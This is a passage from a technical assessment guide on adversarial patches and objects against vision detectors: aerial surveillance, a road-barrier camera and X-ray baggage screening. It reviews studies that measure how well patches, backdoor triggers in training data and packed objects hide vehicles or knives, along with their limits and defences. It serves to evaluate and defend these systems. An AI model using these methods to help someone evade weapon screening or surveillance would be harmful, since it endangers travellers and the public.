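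In *ColorFD*, Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) hid aircraft from three detectors that analyse overhead images, using only the detections that each one returned. The attack hid 71% to 95% of the aircraft, depending on the detector and the version of the attack, while random noise patches hid 3% to 11%. Two white-box attacks run for comparison hid 59% to 95%, so attackers who saw only the detections did about as well as attackers who had the detector's weights. In a small physical test with four model aircraft and a fixed camera, all four went undetected, but Guo and colleagues warn that a significant change in viewpoint or scale can weaken the effect.

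All three attacks tailor the pattern to a particular image and require the system's scores, which an attacker can easily get from a copy of the system. Gupta and colleagues' attack took 0.22 seconds per image on a data-centre processor, with an average of about 800 queries. At the road barrier, 800 attempts at ten-minute intervals would take five and a half days, someone would probably notice, and each attempt would reveal only whether the barrier opened. The assessor therefore needs to find out whether an attacker could obtain a working copy, as well as whether the installed system limits queries.

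### How attackers come to know more

The simplest way for an attacker to get a copy of a system is to buy it. If a scanner or camera is on general sale, the assessor should assume that an attacker can query it privately for as long as they like, and perhaps extract the model. Van Lier and colleagues at TNO list other ways an attacker could obtain a military model: an insider at a partner organisation, interception while several parties train a model together, cyber theft, and reverse engineering of captured or otherwise obtained hardware. They consider success unlikely because military systems have several layers of security, but say the consequences could be severe.

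Attackers can obtain part of a vision model if it was adapted from a public base model. Developers rarely train a vision model from scratch. They download one and adjust it to their task, as Cools and colleagues did, leaving eight of the twelve main layers of each transformer unchanged. Anyone who downloads the same base model has an exact copy of those eight layers. The study did not test an attack designed on the base model alone, but that model would be an obvious surrogate for the adjusted one. A supplier who keeps the adjusted weights secret but publicly names the base model can therefore still expose part of the system.

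An attacker can find it harder to imitate the target's sensor than its model. Van Lier and colleagues added faint noise to whole video frames of military and civilian vehicles, with full knowledge of the detector. Noise designed for daytime infrared cut mAP by 97% on the same kind of footage, but by only 39% on night-time infrared and 29% on visible light. Noise designed for visible light cut it by 75% on its own kind of footage and by 7% or less on infrared. Each kind of footage had its own detector, so part of the drop in the attack's effect came from the change of model. Still, an attack built with the right software but the wrong camera data may work less well than the attacker expects.

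### Patches as triggers for tampered models

The attacks described so far exploit a weakness that a normally trained model happens to have. An attacker who can tamper with the training data can create one. They add a mark to some of the training pictures and change the labels on those pictures, so that the model learns to associate the mark with the wrong answer. This learned association is called a backdoor, and the mark is its trigger. The attacker doesn't need access to the finished weights, but does need access to the data or to a supplier.

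The trigger doesn't have to look strange, because the model learns it like any other object. *DETOUR* (2026) used a mug as the trigger, varied its angle, size and position in the training images, and reports that it worked reliably across views and distances. *BadDet+* (2026) distinguishes triggers that make an object vanish from those that change its label, and notes earlier evidence that triggers added digitally in training work less well as physical objects. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, finds that physical triggers can be highly effective but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality.

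The best military evidence comes from *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 1,456 images of military and civilian vehicles, added a patch to some of the training images and relabelled the vehicles as military trucks. With 20% of the training images altered, the patch later produced that label in at most 10% of cases on YOLOv10. With 30% altered, the best result was 39.4%, and with 40% it was 52.2%, on YOLOv3. At 40%, the detector's F1 score on normal images, which combines precision and recall, had fallen from 94.2% to 71.5%, and a developer would probably have rejected the model.

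Even these rates may overstate the patch's effect. Liezenga and colleagues found that, in many cases, the tampered models mislabelled vehicles as military trucks just as frequently without the patch. The models had been trained on so many false labels that their classifications were unreliable in general. The result suggests that this particular attack is impractical, but it doesn't rule out a subtler one, because the dataset was small and the published attack had done better on larger civilian collections. Liezenga and colleagues also point out that military developers increasingly use open datasets and pretrained models, which outsiders could tamper with.

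Testing a finished model with optimised patches is unlikely to reveal a backdoor that disables the model when an object such as a mug is in view. To check for backdoors, the assessor has to ask who supplied the training data and the base model, and who could have changed them.

### Is there an easier attack?

Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that many of the threats in this research are unrealistic or contrived. A simple test is whether the attacker has an easier or more effective way to reach the same goal. If so, defending against the patch alone achieves little. Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend assessing whether an adversary wants to interfere with the mission, what they could plausibly do, what resources that would take, and what the defender could do about it. Zhang and colleagues also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the researchers behind them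 had picked their best examples.

They ran the comparison themselves on sound. A system had to identify speakers from recordings in Mandarin Chinese, with 100 different speakers. They tried an optimised attack, which adds carefully calculated faint noise, alongside three crude changes to the recordings:

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
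| Optimised attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Reduced sampling rate | 32% |

Reducing the sampling rate (the number of measurements per second of sound) was by far the most effective attack. It needs no knowledge of the model, and a 10% reduction did serious damage without being noticeable to the human ear. The optimised attack needed the weights of the model it was designed for, and it failed when Zhang and colleagues played it into a microphone and sent it by radio. In a separate radio test, even unaltered recordings arrived with too much static for automatic transcription to work.

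The comparison is somewhat unfair because the optimised attack was designed to make systems transcribe the wrong words, not to disguise a speaker. Static might not have outperformed FAKEBOB, a later method that Zhang and colleagues mention. FAKEBOB targets speaker recognition, needs only queries and succeeded in 70% to 100% of over-the-air tests, mostly in quiet laboratories.

An optimised attack may also matter where a defender would notice or counter a crude one. When Zhang and colleagues plotted statistical features of the recordings, the crude changes formed clearly separate groups, while the optimised recordings were much harder to tell from normal ones. A defender who screens recordings this way could catch a reduced sampling rate that a listener would miss. Training the system on several sampling rates would also remove much of the effect of lowering the rate.

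The minimum test of a patch is to compare it with an ordinary object of the same size. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, plain white, plain grey and random patterns caused YOLOv2 to miss 13% to 17% of pedestrians, while optimised patterns caused it to miss 40% to 90%. Optimisation clearly made the patterns more effective, but an attacker would compare the patch with their best alternative, which might be carrying an umbrella or taking a street without a camera.

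At the road barrier, a driver could try a tarpaulin, a different vehicle or another route before resorting to a patch. If the camera recognises covered trucks and there is no other road, the tarpaulin won't work and the driver can't go around. If guards also stop covered vehicles but let painted ones through, a patch has an advantage over a tarpaulin, and the threat is no longer contrived.

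## Testing whether a patch works at real distances and angles

Most published success rates for adversarial patches come from images into which software pasted the patch at full sharpness. When the patch is painted on a truck outdoors, the camera records a smaller, tilted and differently lit copy, which may no longer mislead the model.

### What a patch loses before it reaches the model

Distance usually does the most damage. Drenkow and colleagues found that the scale of a patch in the image was a driving factor in its success, and the scale follows from simple geometry. If each pixel covers g metres of the scene, a flat pattern w metres wide, turned by an angle θ away from the camera, spans

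pixels across = w × cos θ ÷ g

One public collection of satellite images has a resolution of 30 cm per pixel, at which a square pattern one metre wide is about 3 pixels across and covers about 11 pixels. At 15 cm per pixel, it is about 7 pixels across and covers about 44. Turning the pattern 60° away from the camera halves the number of pixels it covers. The smallest patches that RAND designed for such images were 160 pixels wide and contained 25,600 pixels, so very little of their detail can survive at either resolution.

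Distance also blends a patch's colours. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* that shrinking an image mixes neighbouring colours, so a fine black-and-white checkerboard turns grey. The software may blend the patch's colours again by resizing the picture before analysing it.

Lighting can disable a patch even when it is close and in focus. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, in *Breaking the Illusion*, placed a printed patch in an indoor scene of everyday objects and changed one condition at a time. The patch still worked when tilted up to about 40°, but lost its effect when rotated more than 20° in its own plane. Dimming the room made little difference. When the scene was bright enough to overexpose the image, the detector did as well as it had without a patch. However, the camera's exposure was fixed, and an automatic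 camera would have compensated to some degree. Blue to magenta light also defeated the patch, and so did simulated heavy blur.

In the colour test, simulation made the patch look much more dangerous than it was. The detector's mAP with the patch in view was 0.40 under real coloured light, but 0.14 when Schack and colleagues recoloured the image in software to match. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that brighter light weakened printed patches. In the same tests, which used 30 patches and 540 phone pictures, the detector's average precision recovered from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back to 9 metres.

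Yuan and Zhang measured distance and angle together. They fixed printed patches to seven objects, including road signs and a laptop, and took about 300 photographs of each. The attack succeeded if a classifier gave the chosen label. They compared the results with a common shortcut, in which software warps a flat patch to suit the view and pastes it into a picture:

| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed patch | Pasted patch |
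|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 47.19% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 8.33% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 51.72% |

The overall rates differ by only 6.5 percentage points because large errors in opposite directions cancel out. The shortcut overstated the danger by 60 points in close views from the side and understated it beyond 3 metres. The printed patches also did best at 1 to 3 metres and more than 45°, where a poor result would be expected from the geometry. The rows probably contain different mixtures of the seven objects, which may explain this. Either way, the table can't establish a safe viewing angle.

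### The RAND trial in the California desert

RAND tested patches under much harder conditions. Hartnett and colleagues describe the trial in a companion paper to the RAND report by Zhang and colleagues, largely the same team. The researchers drove a Jeep around a property in the Mojave Desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). The drone recorded 22 videos, some with patches on the Jeep or on the ground along its route, and some without patches. Sunlight glared off the bodywork, the wheels threw up dust, and trees hid parts of the vehicle.

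The attacks targeted four versions of the detector Faster R-CNN. One was trained only on everyday photographs and was almost useless on overhead images. The team had trained the others further on satellite images at 30 cm per pixel, aircraft images at 15 cm per pixel, or pictures of a Humvee in the California desert taken by a low-flying drone. The attackers had full knowledge of the detectors.

The team first pasted the patches into test images. The table gives the results for the larger of two patch sizes, alongside those for a random pattern of the same size. Mean average recall is roughly the share of real objects that get a box, however low its score.

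| Detector's extra training | Measure | No patch | Random pattern | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | mAP | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | Recall | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Aircraft images | mAP | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| | Recall | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| Drone images of a Humvee | mAP | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| | Recall | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Zhang and colleagues write that the digital attacks cut detection rates to nearly zero, but they explain in a note that they measured those rates by mAP. The Humvee detector's recall barely changed, so it still drew boxes around most of the Humvees. The patch presumably lowered mAP by adding false boxes with higher scores. Whether an operator would have lost sight of the vehicle depends on the confidence threshold. The satellite detector's mAP could not fall far because it was only 0.05 before the attack, while the winner of a public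 contest on the same images scored 0.28.

The patches did far less in the desert, though the two publications describe the result differently. Zhang and colleagues report that the patches distracted the detectors at low altitude, such as at 100 feet, where the detectors drew two boxes on the Jeep instead of one. The effect stopped once the drone climbed above about that height. The team had expected the patches to attract false boxes and suppress detections nearby. Hartnett and colleagues found no frame in which the patches worked as intended, and they conclude that the patches caused no errors of either kind. Drawing two boxes on one Jeep isn't quite either of the expected effects, which partly explains the difference, but it is still an error, so the accounts don't fully agree. Neither publication describes a frame in which the detectors missed the Jeep entirely.

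Hartnett and colleagues then looked for the cause, and they suspect scale. Printing hadn't ruined the patches, since close-up phone photographs of them still produced false boxes. The unfamiliar background wasn't the cause either, since patches pasted into the desert pictures also worked. In satellite images at 30 cm per pixel, a patch 160 pixels wide represents an object 48 metres across, about the width of an American football field. The printed version was about 40 times narrower. In a digital check, shrinking either the patch or the picture to 89.5% of its size eliminated the effect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a patch for real surveillance distances would have to be at least as big as a football field, which rules out painting one on a moving vehicle as camouflage.

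The trial has serious limits, most of which the team acknowledges. The team judged some results by eye instead of counting them, and tried only one attack method. None of the detectors had a label for a Jeep, two were trained mainly on images of towns, and the satellite version often classified the Jeep as a building. None of the patches was designed to tolerate changes of angle or brightness, and the only one designed to tolerate changes of scale did no better than the rest. In Yuan and Zhang's tests, patches designed without any such variation failed at almost every view except the original, so a careful attacker might use a stronger patch than RAND did.

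The 100-foot limit is also specific to one camera and one size of patch. Nearly all the footage was standard high definition. With the same lens, a camera with twice as many pixels in each direction would record the patch at 200 feet in as much detail as RAND's did at 100. A sharper camera helps the detector, but it also captures more of the patch's detail.

### Testing the 3.3-second estimate

Even a very good patch might fail often enough to give a vehicle away. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch with a 99% success rate would still let the detector identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds of video, which they consider enough to track it. If s is the success rate and r is the number of independent looks per second, then

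average wait for a correct detection = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) × r)

If a patch fools the detector in 99% of frames (s = 0.99), the detector needs 100 frames on average to detect the object correctly. This takes 3.3 seconds, assuming 30 frames per second and errors that are uncorrelated between frames.

The second assumption is unrealistic, because neighbouring frames look so alike. The number of independent looks is therefore well below the frame rate, and the estimate is very sensitive to it:

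| Independent looks per second | Average wait | Distance driven at 50 km/h | Chance of a detection within a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.3 seconds | 46 m | Over 99.9% |
| 1 | 100 seconds | 1.4 km | 45% |
| 0.1 | About 17 minutes | 14 km | 6% |

RAND did not measure how quickly the looks become independent. That rate would depend on how fast the vehicle turns and the camera moves around it. A single correct frame is also a weak basis for a track, because it is indistinguishable from a one-frame phantom.

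On the other hand, the assumed 99% success rate favors the attacker and is far above the rates Yuan and Zhang measured with printed patches. At 90% and one look per second, the average wait is 10 seconds. RAND's conclusion that a moving vehicle will eventually be detected is reasonable, but the 3.3-second figure shouldn't go into a risk assessment.

### Patches that worked from above

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues at the University of Adelaide found that patches had a clear effect from well above 100 feet. They filmed cars on a street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and cars in a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They had full knowledge of the detector, a YOLOv3 model that they had trained further on the same aircraft images that RAND used.

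Du and colleagues probably got a better result than RAND because of how they prepared their patches. Size doesn't explain it, since the patches they put on cars were smaller than RAND's. They optimised each patch on pictures of the same street or car park where they tested it, taken from the same height, and allowed for small changes in size, rotation and brightness, so they knew almost exactly how it would look to the camera.

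Their main measure, the objectness score ratio, is based on YOLOv3's confidence that a box contains any object. It is the average score with the patch divided by the average score without it, so a car whose average falls from 0.92 to 0.23 has a ratio of 0.25. They also calculate a normalised detection rate, which compares how often the score stays above a threshold with and without the patch. If the detector finds a car in 90% of frames without a patch and 27% with one, the normalised rate is 0.30. This rate is more useful to an operator, who sees only detections above the threshold.

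On the street, patches on the cars gave ratios between 0.197 and 0.343, while patches on the ground around them gave 0.429 and 0.748. In the car park, Du and colleagues tested only patches on cars, and the ratios were 0.208 for a blue car, 0.509 for a grey one and 0.746 for a white one. If the white car's score started at about 0.9, its average with the patch was about 0.67, still above a threshold of 0.50.

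The outdoor tests compared each patch only with no patch, not with a plain poster. In the digital tests on the car park, even a random pattern lowered the score by 51% on average. Outdoors, the scores for the grey and white cars fell by 49% and 25%, so an ordinary printed sheet might have done as well. The blue car's 79% drop is harder to explain this way.

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (June 2026), Woo and Lee used the same scenes and type of detector. They measured the average objectness reduction rate, the percentage fall in each car's score averaged over all the cars. In digital images, patches around the car did best, with a reduction of 85.51%, compared with 72.59% for patches on the car. Outdoors, patches on the car did better. Woo and Lee suggest that this is because a patch on the car moves with it and stays visible, while the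 effect of a patch on the ground depends on precise alignment.

This explanation is plausible, but the study adds no new outdoor evidence. Woo and Lee credit their table of outdoor results to Du and colleagues, and its scores and frame counts are identical to the earlier ones. Woo and Lee's abstract gives the range for patches on cars as 0.197 to 0.343, which leaves out the weaker results from the car park.

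Their digital results are new, and they show how much a ranking can depend on the measure:

| Patch | Average score reduction | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.22% |
| On the car, random pattern | 29.06% | 20.01% |
| On the car, optimised | 72.59% | 5.98% |
| Around the car, random pattern | 20.65% | 27.28% |
| Around the car, optimised | 85.51% | 7.46% |

Measured by mAP, the patch on the car was already the stronger one before it was printed. Woo and Lee attribute the fall in performance mainly to the optimised patterns, but a random pattern on the car accounts for 36 of the 50 points of mAP lost. Their finding that training with simulated weather doesn't improve a patch also depends on the measure. In all six comparisons, patches trained this way reduced scores less, but lowered mAP more, than patches trained without it.

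The Adelaide trial is a closer match for the road camera than RAND's trial. The road camera stays in one place, the lane fixes the distance, and an attacker can photograph the scene from nearby. Someone hiding from a surveillance aircraft can't control its height or viewing angle, and has much less chance to rehearse.

### Patches designed to survive rescaling

If patches fail when they appear small in the image, attackers will try to design around this. Bagley and colleagues grouped a patch's pixels into larger areas of uniform colour during optimisation, so that less detail disappears when the image shrinks. In digital tests, YOLOv2's average precision at detecting people was 92.23% with a random patch, 24.97% with a well-known older patch and 16.28% with the best new one. The score without a patch was 100% by definition, because the researchers used the detector's own output as the correct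 answer.

Their physical test is better controlled than most. They showed each patch on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures in a laboratory with controlled lighting, so that only the patch changed between trials. They filmed from 2 to 9 metres and from various angles, and used a blank screen and random noise as controls. They recorded the detector's highest score in each frame and averaged these scores across frames.

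The new patches usually beat the older one, but the effect of every optimised patch tended to fade with distance, with large, unexplained jumps along the way. The detector also became less sure of the figures without a patch as the camera moved back, so a tester who had measured only the optimised patches could have mistaken this for a stronger attack. The patches failed in most of the positions tried with real people, whose clothing and posture also shift a worn patch. Bagley and colleagues also physically tested the patches on detectors they hadn't been designed for, and found the results too poor to report.

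This is a modest improvement at short range, against a detector from 2017. A screen also avoids the losses that come with printing. Coarser patterns should survive the slight resizing that cancelled RAND's patches, so defenders can't rely on analysing each image at several scales to disrupt patches, although no design can fit much of a pattern into 11 pixels.

### What a sound field test reports

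A useful test report groups results by distance and angle and gives the number of pixels across the patch in each group, so that readers can convert the results for a different camera. It also records the lighting and whether the camera set its exposure automatically. Averages over all conditions hide too much of the variation between them, as the results for pasted patches in Yuan and Zhang's comparison show.

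The test needs two controls, one without a patch and one with a plain poster of the same size in the same place. For moving objects, the unit of analysis should be a whole pass rather than a frame, since a single detection may be enough to set off the alarm.

Suppose testers drive a truck past the road camera 40 times with each kind of panel, at one range of distances and angles:

| Panel on the truck | No report during the pass | Reported as a bus | Reported only under another wrong label |
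|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Plain poster | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Optimised patch | 14 | 1 | 8 |

The patch caused some kind of error in 23 of 40 passes, an untargeted success rate of 57.5%. It hid the truck in 35% of passes and produced the chosen label, "bus", in only 2.5%. It hid the truck in 8 more passes than a plain poster did, which helps a driver who wants to go unreported, but a driver who needs the bus lane to open gains almost nothing. Reporting separate rates matters even more when conditions vary, because Yuan and Zhang found that untargeted and hiding attacks worked over a wider range of views than targeted ones.

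A small number of passes can't rule out a patch that works occasionally. If a patch fails in all 40 independent passes, its true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 passes without a success in each condition.

Few operators have the resources for that, so Yuan and Zhang propose testing in a detailed 3D reconstruction of the real site, built from photographs. Across all views, the success rate was 45.96% in the reconstruction and 45.26% with printed patches. Beyond 3 metres, the reconstruction was much less accurate. In views from nearly straight ahead, it predicted a 42% success rate, while the printed patches achieved 25%. Testers would still need real passes to check the reconstruction's predictions at the distances where most cameras watch a road.

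## Baggage X-ray screening

A baggage scanner removes most of the conditions that weaken patches outdoors. The bag passes at a short, fixed distance, and sunlight, dust and camera exposure don't affect the image. But most patches consist only of colour and surface texture, which the scanner doesn't record.

### How the image forms

The scanner sends X-rays through the bag and measures what comes out on the far side. For a narrow beam of one energy passing through one material,

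I = I₀ exp(−μx)

where I₀ is the intensity going in, I is the intensity coming out, and x is the thickness of the material (not the scene, as in the earlier notation). The attenuation coefficient μ depends on the material's density and atomic number and on the energy of the beam.

Carbon, the usual pigment in black ink, has an attenuation coefficient of about 0.335 per centimetre at 100 keV, an energy within the range of baggage scanners. A 10-micrometre layer of ink, which is thick for print, lets through exp(−0.335 × 0.001), or 99.97% of the beam, while a 5 cm block of carbon lets through 19%. A printed patch is therefore almost invisible to the scanner. To put a misleading pattern into an X-ray image, an attacker has to pack an object that absorbs a noticeable part of the beam.

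Since only the product μx affects the result, a thick piece of a weak absorber can look the same as a thin piece of a strong one. Most scanners therefore measure at two or more energies. How μ changes with energy depends on the material, so software can estimate the type of material and colour the image on the officer's screen accordingly.

When objects overlap, their effects add up inside the exponent:

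I = I₀ exp(−(μ₁x₁ + μ₂x₂ + …))

A 2-D X-ray image records the total absorption along each line through the bag, so it doesn't show which object is in front. A detector may have to recognise a knife with a shoe and a phone charger showing through it.

### The first physical attack

Liu and colleagues' *X-Adv* was, to their knowledge, the first study to test physical adversarial objects against X-ray detectors. In their threat model, the attacker packs an object in their own luggage and has no contact with the scanner or its software. The study tested both white-box and black-box attacks. In the black-box attacks, the attacker knows only what the detector is for and designs the object using a surrogate model trained for the same task. Simply blocking the scanner's view of a weapon doesn't count as an adversarial attack, and Liu and colleagues note that inspectors would easily notice the obstruction.

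The first tests were digital and used two public collections. OPIXray has 8,885 images of knives and scissors in luggage. HiXray has 45,364 images from airport scanners, labelled for items such as laptops, phones, chargers and water, with no guns or knives. Of the four detectors tested, SSD and Faster R-CNN are general-purpose, while DOAM and LIM add X-ray-specific modules to a general detector. The table gives mAP on OPIXray, and its black-box column shows the range for objects designed on each of the other three detectors.

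| Detector | No attack | Unoptimised object | White-box attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 72.23% | 61.46% | 19.20% | 26.90–45.60% |
| Faster R-CNN | 64.92% | 53.05% | 23.33% | 28.37–30.01% |
| DOAM | 74.02% | 67.79% | 23.05% | 38.59–55.12% |
| LIM | 73.07% | 66.44% | 22.46% | 39.31–53.67% |

The unoptimised object is a control, like a plain poster in a camera test. It lowered mAP by about 9 points on average, compared with 49 for the white-box attack, so most of the effect came from optimisation. The black-box attacks lowered mAP by 32 points on average. On HiXray, average mAP fell from about 65% to 36% under white-box attack and 45% under black-box attack, but detection of laptops barely changed.

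These black-box conditions favour the attacker. The surrogate and the target were trained on the same dataset, and DOAM and LIM are additions to general detectors, so the four models may be more alike than they appear. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues designed objects using a DOAM model trained on HiXray and used them against one trained on OPIXray. The second model's mAP fell to 29.40%, almost as low as under the white-box attack. The attacker therefore didn't need the target's training images, or even images of the same kinds of prohibited item, but did use the same type of detector.

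### The test on a commercial scanner

For the physical test, the team packed real objects among belongings borrowed from staff and students, and scanned the luggage with a commercial machine of a type common at stations and airports. This produced 80 attack images. Liu and colleagues then ran three detectors on them:

| Detector | No attack | Arranged as designed | Slightly shifted | Arranged at random |
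|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOAM | 91.35% | 33.16% | 50.97% | 76.17% |
| LIM | 96.20% | 29.46% | 51.38% | 77.26% |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.35% | 24.67% | 57.38% | 75.57% |

Real X-ray scanning hardly weakened the attack, whereas printed patches usually lose far more of their effect outdoors. The physical attack was clearly weaker than the digital one on the same images only for DOAM. It was almost equal for LIM and slightly stronger for Faster R-CNN, although Liu and colleagues describe the physical results as weaker.

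Movement inside the bag weakened the attack. A slight shift restored 18 to 33 points of mAP, and a random arrangement restored most of the loss. The remaining fall of 15 to 20 points may not be due to the design at all, since unoptimised objects had reduced mAP by up to 12 points in the digital tests. Scanning the same luggage with unoptimised objects would have separated the two effects. Luggage shifts when someone lifts it onto a conveyor, so the middle column is probably a better guide than the one before it.

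The study used a commercial scanner only to produce images. The scanner's own detection software was a trade secret, so the team substituted detectors that they had trained themselves. The results are good evidence that an adversarial object can still fool a detector when imaged by a real X-ray scanner, but they don't measure how often any vendor's alarm would fail. The experiment therefore doesn't support the introduction, which describes a successful attack on "a commercial X-ray security inspection system", or the ethics statement, which lists commercial systems among those that attackers can easily deceive.

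The team also released XAD, a collection of 5,587 X-ray images. Of these, 4,537 are ordinary training images. The other 1,050 show 210 arrangements of luggage, each scanned once without an attack and four times with attacks of increasing severity, for a total of 840 adversarial images. Because the five scans of each arrangement show the same belongings, differences between them are mostly due to the attack. DOAM's mAP fell from 91.74% on the clean scans to 72.98%, 50.10%, 30.83% and 27.50% at the four attack levels. The only prohibited items are knives and scissors, so the collection can't be used to assess gun detection.

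### Hiding an item from the detector

All the results so far are for the untargeted attack, but someone carrying a knife needs the detector to report nothing. Liu and colleagues tested this goal separately, and only in digital images, by targeting the label "background". This targeted attack caused more missed detections than the untargeted one.

OPIXray's test images contain about 1,770 prohibited items. If the evaluation used all of them, the detector missed about 92% (1,632) under the targeted attack and about 72% (1,274) under the untargeted attack. A detection counted only if its confidence reached 0.8. At that level, a detector also misses items without an attack, and a checkpoint could use a lower threshold. To estimate the danger at a checkpoint, a tester would need to count misses at that checkpoint's threshold, with and without the attack.

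### How far the countermeasures helped

Liu and colleagues tested three defences. The simplest added random patches to some training images so that the detector learned to find prohibited items despite the patches. On OPIXray, this raised DOAM's mAP under attack from 23.05% to 46.69% and had almost no effect on performance on images without an attack. In the physical test, it raised mAP from 33.16% to 51.16%.

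Adversarial training, in which the detector learns from attacked images, helped more when those images came from X-Adv. An SSD detector trained this way scored 53.47% under attack and 73.49% without an attack, while the undefended SSD scored 19.20% under attack. A model with the same defence scored 59.15% in the physical test. Training on faint noise spread over the whole image gave only limited protection, as expected, because such noise differs from a patch. Even with the best defence, the attack lowered mAP by about 20 points on OPIXray and 32 points in the physical test.

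The third defence was a separate classifier for detecting tampered scans. Liu and colleagues trained it on a different attack and concluded that it fails to generalise, because its accuracy at detecting X-Adv was only 57% to 63% on OPIXray and 75% to 77% on HiXray. However, the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen tampered scan gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, was between 96% and 99%. The classifier therefore ranked the scans very well, but its threshold for labelling a scan as tampered was badly set. Moving the threshold might recover much of the lost accuracy, although the defender would need examples of the new attack to know where to set it.

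None of these defences requires a new scanner, and they can be combined. Before relying on one, a buyer should ask the vendor to test it against an attacker who knows about the defence and designs the object to defeat it.

### Clutter, concealment and a change of scanner

Detectors also miss prohibited items even without an attack. The 2025 comparison *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* tested ten detectors on six public collections, including OPIXray and HiXray. All figures here use an overlap threshold of 0.5.

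Overlapping objects made little difference to detection. In OPIXray, which groups its test images by how much other objects cover the prohibited item, mAP was 1 to 5 points lower for the most covered group than for the least. Deliberate concealment had a larger effect. In PIDray, a collection from airport, subway and railway checkpoints, mAP was 11 to 20 points lower for deliberately hidden items than for single items in the easy group. A smuggler may therefore gain something from ordinary concealment, without any knowledge of machine learning. The physical attack reduced the detectors' performance more than this, even after a slight shift, but the two sets of results come from different images and detectors.

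A change of scanner can be just as damaging. Scanners differ in the colour, depth and texture of their images, partly because of wear. The EDS collection contains images from three machines, and the researchers trained each detector on images from one machine and tested it on images from another. Average mAP ranged from 41.6% to 65.3%, depending on the detector. These averages don't show how much the change of scanner reduced performance, because the researchers did not also test each detector on the machine used for training.

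On test images from the second scanner, all ten detectors scored 8 to 24 points higher after training on images from the third scanner than after training on images from the first. DINO, for example, scored 64.5% after training on the third and 40.4% after training on the first. The two sets of training images also differed in content, so the scanner may not explain the whole gap. Still, an operator who replaces a scanner or moves software to a different scanner model should repeat the acceptance test.

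Co-DETR, the detector that handled a change of scanner best, was also the slowest. It took 187 milliseconds per image on a consumer graphics card, which is slow for video but probably fast enough for bags on a conveyor. DOAM and LIM, the X-ray modules in the X-Adv tests, made a modern detector less accurate in this comparison, so the detectors that Liu and colleagues attacked are well behind the best now available. On cameras, newer detectors resisted old patches better, but tests are needed to show whether the same is true for X-ray.

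Another weakness of these evaluations is that most test images contain a prohibited item, although such items are rare in real luggage. In SIXray, a collection of about 1.06 million images from subway stations, only about 1% contain one. At that rate, 10 of every 1,000 bags would contain a prohibited item, and a detector with a 2% false-alarm rate would flag about 20 harmless ones. If the operator lowered the confidence threshold to resist attacks and the false-alarm rate rose to 10%, there would be 99 false alarms. The added false alarms limit how far an operator can lower the threshold.

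### What happens at the checkpoint

The effect of a missed detection depends on what the checkpoint uses the software for. According to the 2025 comparison, people still do most of the inspection, and the vast majority of scanners in use produce 2-D images from a single direction.

US airports are moving to computed tomography (CT), which combines many X-ray measurements into a 3-D image. The inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security described a programme to replace more than 2,000 checkpoint X-ray units with CT (DHS OIG, 2021). Under a July 2019 requirements document, the new machines had to highlight regions of interest automatically, following a detection standard set by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). TSA's web page for travellers, *Computed Tomography*, describes algorithms that look for explosives and other threats, and an image that officers can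 rotate.

Detecting explosives is a different task from the one that X-Adv attacked. The National Academies point out that CT cannot detect explosives by itself, but produces an image of the bag that software then searches for threats. LLNL, a US national laboratory, describes a certified explosive detection system for checked bags as a scanning device together with an automated detection algorithm. Explosives have no fixed shape, so the software relies mainly on material properties such as density. Knives and guns are made of ordinary materials, so a detector recognises them mainly by shape. An object that confuses shape recognition doesn't alter the density of an explosive elsewhere in the bag. The X-Adv results therefore don't show whether explosives alarms are vulnerable. A checkpoint may also have certified explosives detection but no automatic alarm for knives, in which case there is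 no weapon detector to attack.

A requirement from 2019 and a general description for travellers can't establish which alarms a checkpoint runs in 2026, so the assessor has to ask the operator. The assessor also needs to know whether an officer looks at every image or only at those with an alarm. If officers see every image, an attack on the software removes the box around a knife but leaves the knife on the screen. The officer may still miss it, especially after learning to rely on the boxes. If officers see only images with alarms, a missed detection clears the bag. Which images officers see may differ between carry-on and checked luggage, and between countries.

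Liu and colleagues say that a smuggler would still find it hard to get through, because inspectors also check the luggage. They reported their results to two suppliers of X-ray inspection systems and to an airport checkpoint, and advised the checkpoint to keep using human inspectors. An adversarial object appears on the screen, so an officer who doesn't recognise it may open the bag.

Additional views should make an attack harder. If a scanner takes images from two directions and an alarm on either one is enough, the object has to hide the weapon in both. The loss of effect after a slight shift suggests that this would be difficult, since a second direction changes the image much more. CT adds another obstacle because software and officers can use its 3-D reconstruction to separate objects that overlap in a flat image. However, the X-Adv tests used only 2-D images, so a buyer should ask for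 results on the actual type of scanner.

### Which wrong answers help a smuggler

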